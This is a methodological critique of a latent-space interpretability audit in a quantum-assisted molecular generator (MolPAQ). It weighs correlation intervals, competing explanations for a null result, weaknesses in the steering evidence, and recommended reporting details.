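### What the correlations exclude

The audit covered latent dimension 2 and 669 valid molecules. The paper does not report the intervals in the last column, which come from Fisher's transformation.

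| Property | Spearman correlation | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QED | −0.052 | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.02 |
| SA | −0.032 | 0.40 | −0.11 to 0.04 |
| logP | −0.008 | 0.84 | −0.08 to 0.07 |

Even at the far end of the QED interval, dimension 2 would account for only 1.6% of the variance in the molecules' QED ranks. All three intervals lie far below the 0.5 minimum suggested earlier for saying that a dimension carries a property.

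Whether the correlations are negligible is a separate question, and Naqvi and Peng set no threshold for deciding it. With a threshold of 0.10, SA and logP would have passed an equivalence test, because their 90% intervals (−0.095 to 0.032 and −0.072 to 0.056) lie within ±0.10. The result for QED was inconclusive, as shown earlier.

### The chemical argument for a distributed code

Naqvi and Peng attribute the null result to a deliberate design choice. They argue that drug-likeness and synthetic accessibility arise from nonlinear interactions among structural motifs, electronic features and steric constraints (limits on how atoms fit together in space). They think a distributed code captures such properties more naturally than separate axes do. They add that the quantum circuit mixes its inputs, so properties arise from many dimensions together.

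However, a property can be complicated to compute from a structure and still have its own latent dimension. *Interpretable Molecular Graph Generation via Monotonic Constraints* (2022) adds a training term to a molecule generator that rewards a steady relationship between each property and one latent variable. Single variables then controlled molecular weight and drug-likeness. Without the term, the properties fluctuated as the variables changed. So drug-likeness can follow an axis if training encourages it, but the comparison suggests it may not otherwise.

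The argument also does not fit the three properties equally well. It fits logP worst, because RDKit, the software Naqvi and Peng used, calculates logP by summing contributions from individual atoms. Yet logP has the correlation closest to zero. SA is also partly a sum, since it combines contributions from molecular fragments with a penalty for features such as large rings and unusual ring fusions.

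QED is the best case for the argument, but it also shows how the test could miss a property's dependence on a single axis. QED is a desirability score, so it can peak at a middle value of a property such as molecular weight. If dimension 2 steadily increased molecular weight, QED might rise and then fall, leaving a Spearman correlation near zero. That result would reflect a non-monotonic relationship with one axis rather than a distributed code.

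Interactions among motifs also do not rule out a substantial linear code. In the molecule VAE that Elabid and colleagues studied, a linear probe explained 46% of the variance in QED.

The quantum circuit adds little to the argument. Its first operation is an ordinary linear layer, which can mix all the latent dimensions just as the first layer of a classical network can. Naqvi and Peng built a version of MolPAQ with a classical network instead of the circuit, but they don't report a latent audit of it. Running the same test on both versions would show whether the circuit makes a difference.

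### What a linear spread would have looked like

If a distributed code is linear and uses only a few dimensions, some of those dimensions should individually correlate with the property. Suppose nine dimensions vary independently, contribute equally to QED, and together have a multiple correlation of $R=0.5$ with it. Each then correlates with QED at $|r|=0.5/\sqrt9\approx0.17$. With 669 molecules, a test at the 5% level would detect a correlation of this size about 99% of the time.

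The observed value of −0.052 is about three standard errors from −0.17, and it is about 36 times as likely if the true correlation is zero as if it is −0.17, so the audit is good evidence against this particular distributed code. A weaker linear code remains possible, because the negative end of the 95% interval corresponds to an even spread with $R\approx0.38$.

An uneven spread is harder to exclude. If QED lies along a random direction in the nine-dimensional code, dimension 2 may happen to contribute very little. For a random direction, the correlation would be non-significant about 32% of the time with $R=0.5$ and about 18% of the time with $R=0.9$. So even if a linear probe could predict QED very well from all nine dimensions, one chosen dimension might easily give this null result.

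If the other eight dimensions stayed fixed while dimension 2 moved, the correlation in a linear code would be 1 or −1, as in the earlier traversal example, instead of 0.17. A null would then exclude any linear code that includes dimension 2, unless randomness in the decoding hid the effect. With such randomness, an upper limit of 0.13 on the correlation would mean that moving the dimension caused at most about 1.6% of the property's variance.

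A fixed traversal from a single starting code could still miss an interaction, because the slope may happen to be zero there.

### Which code, and which sample?

Naqvi and Peng do not state whether they fixed the other dimensions, what range dimension 2 covered, or how many codes failed to produce a valid molecule. At the 78.7% validity they report for random codes, 669 valid molecules would require about 850 attempts, and the correlation would exclude about 180 failures.

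They describe the property values in their scatter plots as noise-like clouds across the whole latent range. If only dimension 2 had varied and decoding involved no randomness, each property would depend on a single number, and neighbouring points should usually have similar values. The clouds therefore suggest that other inputs varied too, although the assembly step may also have turned small changes in the code into abrupt changes in the molecule.

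They also don't state which code dimension 2 belongs to, and they never give the size of the β-VAE's full code. They mention the number nine only when they describe the version with a classical network, where it is the size of the code that enters the generator. Because the 669 molecules came from the generator, dimension 2 is probably one of these nine.

If so, the null result is more surprising than it first appears, because the generator's inputs are supposed to be the dimensions that correlated most strongly with the properties in the encoded QM9 molecules. A lack of correlation in the generated molecules could then mean that the relationship disappeared somewhere between the code and the finished molecule.

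Naqvi, Rahman and Peng, in *De Novo Antibiotic-Like Molecule Design via Descriptor-Guided Patch-Based GANs* (2026), describe a closely related generator that makes this plausible. It has no quantum circuit and was trained on 4,607 antibiotic-like molecules. They chose nine latent dimensions for their high Pearson correlations with QED, SA and logP, and report that several were steadily related to these properties. But when they gave the trained generator random codes, they saw no consistent gradient in any of the three. They judged this by eye from a two-dimensional map of the patches, so it is weak evidence. Still, an axis that correlates with a property among encoded molecules may not do so among generated ones.

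The related paper also presents steady relationships with single dimensions as an advantage of the design, whereas the MolPAQ paper presents the absence of such relationships as an advantage. Both generators rank the axes by correlation before using them, so assessing this difference requires measurements from both.

### Seven explanations for the same null

The table assumes that all nine dimensions varied at random. Even if the true correlation is zero, a test at the 5% level gives a null result only about 95% of the time, so no explanation can make a null result much more likely than that.

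| Explanation | How well it predicts the null | Test that would separate it from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Another dimension carries the property | Very well, about 95% | Correlate all nine dimensions with the property and see whether one stands out |
| A linear code spreads the property over all nine | Badly if the spread is even (about 1% for $R=0.5$), moderately if it is random (32%) | Check whether a linear probe on the whole code succeeds although no dimension stands out |
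| The property depends on an interaction or a curve | Very well if positive and negative slopes cancel | Compare linear and nonlinear probes, and measure slopes from many starting codes |
| Dimension 2 is passive | Very well | Set it to zero and see whether the patches stay the same |
| The assembly step overrides its effect | Well if the override is nearly complete | Measure the property of both candidate molecules before selection, and check whether the patch changed |
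| Dimension 2 covered a restricted range | Well for a weak effect, badly for a strong one | Repeat the test over the full range |
| The code does not contain the property | Very well | Check whether any probe on the whole code beats shuffled labels, after a positive control |

The null result cannot distinguish between explanations that all predict a correlation near zero. It mainly makes an even linear spread, one of the simplest forms of the distributed code that Naqvi and Peng propose, much less likely.

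Naqvi and Peng report only one of the nine dimensions, dimension 2, and don't explain why they chose it. Another dimension could obviously be aligned with a property. If each of the three properties has its own dimension, a dimension chosen at random has a 67% chance of carrying none of them.

They may already have the data to test this explanation. In a separate experiment, they generated 50,000 molecules from random codes and calculated QED and logP for the roughly 39,000 valid ones. If they kept the codes, they could correlate every dimension with both properties and fit probes to the whole code without generating new molecules. With that sample, one planned test could detect a correlation of about 0.014 with 80% power.

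An interaction would fit the paper's account best, but there is also reason to expect curves, because the circuit's inputs set rotation angles, which repeat after a full turn. Over a wide enough range, a property could rise and fall several times as dimension 2 increases. The scatter plots make one broad curve unlikely, but rapid oscillations might look like noise.

*EVA-Flow* (2026) shows how to test for passive dimensions. It describes a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules in different environments. None of the model's latent dimensions passed the 0.01 variance threshold for being active. The researchers set the entire latent code to zero while keeping all later random draws the same, and the quality of the results hardly changed. They concluded that the model's performance did not depend on information in the code. For MolPAQ, one would set only dimension 2 to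 zero and compare the patches before assembly, since assembly could hide a small change.

A restricted range matters most for weak effects. In the even linear code with $R=0.5$, reducing the standard deviation of dimension 2 to 30% of that of the other dimensions lowers its correlation from 0.17 to 0.05, almost exactly the observed magnitude. If dimension 2 alone carried the property with a correlation of 0.9, the same restriction would lower the correlation only to 0.53. A narrow range of the *property* is a less convincing explanation, because software calculates all three properties from the structure with no random error.

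The last explanation is hard to defend in its strict form, because the code determines every property of the molecule if the generator and assembly step involve no randomness. "No encoding" can then mean only that the relationship is too irregular for a probe to learn, or that the β-VAE's code for real molecules lacks information about the property. Testing these two claims requires different samples.

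The measurements need checking as well. Naqvi and Peng list two molecules from the traversal with the best trade-offs among the three properties. The printed text strings describe the same molecule, written from opposite ends, yet the QED values are 0.80 and 0.76, and SA and logP differ too. According to the main text, the strings are truncated, so the complete molecules may be different. If they are the same, the properties were either miscalculated or matched to the wrong molecules, and such errors could also weaken correlations.

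### The property loss and the choice of axes

The strongest evidence that the β-VAE's code contains the properties is its training, in which the extra network has to predict them from the code. *Automatic chemical design using a data-driven continuous representation of molecules* (2016) found that this kind of training arranges molecules by property. In a plot of the first two principal components, molecules with high values lay in one region and those with low values in another. Models trained without property prediction showed no discernible pattern.

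A gradient across such a map shows that the property is easy to read from the code, but the gradient can run in any direction. As explained earlier, a prediction loss favours an axis only under special conditions, such as when the predictor receives noisy codes and its loss has a large weight. MolPAQ may meet these conditions. Naqvi and Peng write the predictor as a function of the sampled code but don't give the weight of its loss. In the related generator, Naqvi and colleagues gave the property loss a weight of 5 and the KL term a weight of 0.1. If MolPAQ's weights are similar, the property loss is a reason to expect more alignment than in an ordinary VAE.

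The selection of axes is also hard to reconcile with a widely distributed code. Suppose the full code spread a property evenly over 64 uncorrelated dimensions. Keeping nine would preserve only 9/64, or 14%, of the variance that the full code explains. The selection works well only if the information is concentrated in a few axes. In discussing the weak control of logP, Naqvi and Peng write that the conditioner learned mainly from axes correlated with QED.

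A high rank does not prove that a dimension is aligned with a property, because some dimensions will always rank highest, even if their correlations are tiny. The correlations themselves would show whether there is alignment for encoded molecules. Naqvi and Peng must have calculated them to choose the axes, but the paper does not include them. A table of these correlations would be more informative than the audit of dimension 2.

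### The steering results

Naqvi and Peng argue that MolPAQ is interpretable in a different sense, because users can steer it by specifying properties. They tested this with all nine combinations of targets at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of QED and logP in QM9. The table gives the median properties of the generated molecules when the two targets rose together.

| Target percentile for QED and logP | QED | logP | SA |
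|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 0.53 | 2.99 | 4.49 |
| 50th | 0.53 | 3.23 | 4.54 |
| 75th | 0.56 | 2.98 | 4.62 |

They describe the control of QED as tight, with a typical error of about 0.07. But median QED did not change between the first two targets and rose by only 0.03 at the third. The interquartile range within each group was about 0.10. If QED is roughly normal within groups, the differences between the three medians account for only about 3.5% of its variance. With about 200 molecules per group, the rise of 0.03 is probably not due to chance, but it is small. The logP target rose at the same time, so we cannot tell from these three groups which target caused it.

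An error of 0.07 is also hard to judge without a baseline. The median QED in QM9 is 0.47. A generator that produced molecules with a QED of 0.53 whatever the target would miss the middle target by only 0.06. *Conditional Synthesis of 3D Molecules with Time Correction Sampler* (2024) compares the error of conditional generation with a naive upper bound, and treats a lower error as evidence that the generator uses the requested property. Naqvi and Peng give no such comparison.

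They sampled 512 molecules for each target, but the medians describe only about 200 valid ones. Elsewhere they report 100% validity for generation from requested properties, and they don't explain the difference. Excluding more than half of the outputs could create an apparent response to the target or hide a real one.

For logP, the typical error was about 2.9 and the correlation with the target was below 0.1. Naqvi and Peng attribute this partly to the training features and partly to the assembly step, whose rules favour logP values of about 3.0 to 3.5. This explanation does not require a distributed code, and it could equally well explain the null result for logP in the latent audit.

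Better steering would still not show that the code is distributed. The conditioner can change all nine dimensions at once, but its effect could come mainly from one of them. One could test this by recording the nine values for each target and then changing them one at a time.

Naqvi and Peng also write that properties shift smoothly when several latent variables change together, and cite Section 4.12 of their paper. That section reports an ablation in which they replaced the quantum circuit with a classical network of similar size. Mean QED was 0.499 with the circuit and 0.488 without it, and the share of molecules with an aromatic ring was 34.0% with the circuit and 30.8% without it. The ablation may show what the circuit contributes, but it doesn't test what happens when several latent variables change together.

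The ablation is more useful as evidence about the assembly step. Mean logP was 3.40 with the circuit and 3.21 with the classical network, while the median in QM9 is 0.28. Both versions produced molecules far more fat-soluble than those the β-VAE had learned to encode, so the cause is probably something they share. The assembly step is a strong candidate, though the conditioner's training is another. The paper's logP results therefore support an override at least as well as they support a distributed code.

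### How to report the result

A report that stays within the evidence could read:

Across 669 valid molecules, latent dimension 2 had Spearman correlations of −0.052 with QED (95% interval −0.13 to 0.02), −0.032 with SA (−0.11 to 0.04) and −0.008 with logP (−0.08 to 0.07). For codes sampled this way, none of the three properties rises or falls steadily with the dimension. The audit did not test other dimensions, combinations of dimensions or curved relationships. It also cannot distinguish between four explanations for the result: the properties may be encoded across several dimensions, they may align with a different dimension, dimension 2 may be passive, or the assembly step may override its effect.

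Elabid and colleagues provide a good model for the supporting details. They give the sizes of their data splits, the random seed, the number of starting molecules, the range and number of steps in each traversal, and the settings of every probe, and they released their code and trained models. Any audit of this kind should disclose:

- which latent code it examined, how many dimensions that code has, and which of them are passive;
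- how the auditor chose the dimensions and properties, with results for every one tested;
- where the codes came from, the range they covered, and whether the other dimensions varied;
- how many outputs were invalid or duplicates, and what happened to them;
- the property values before and after any filtering or selection;
- the smallest correlation that would matter, the confidence intervals, and the result of a positive control;
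- the held-out scores of linear and nonlinear probes on the whole code, with their baselines.
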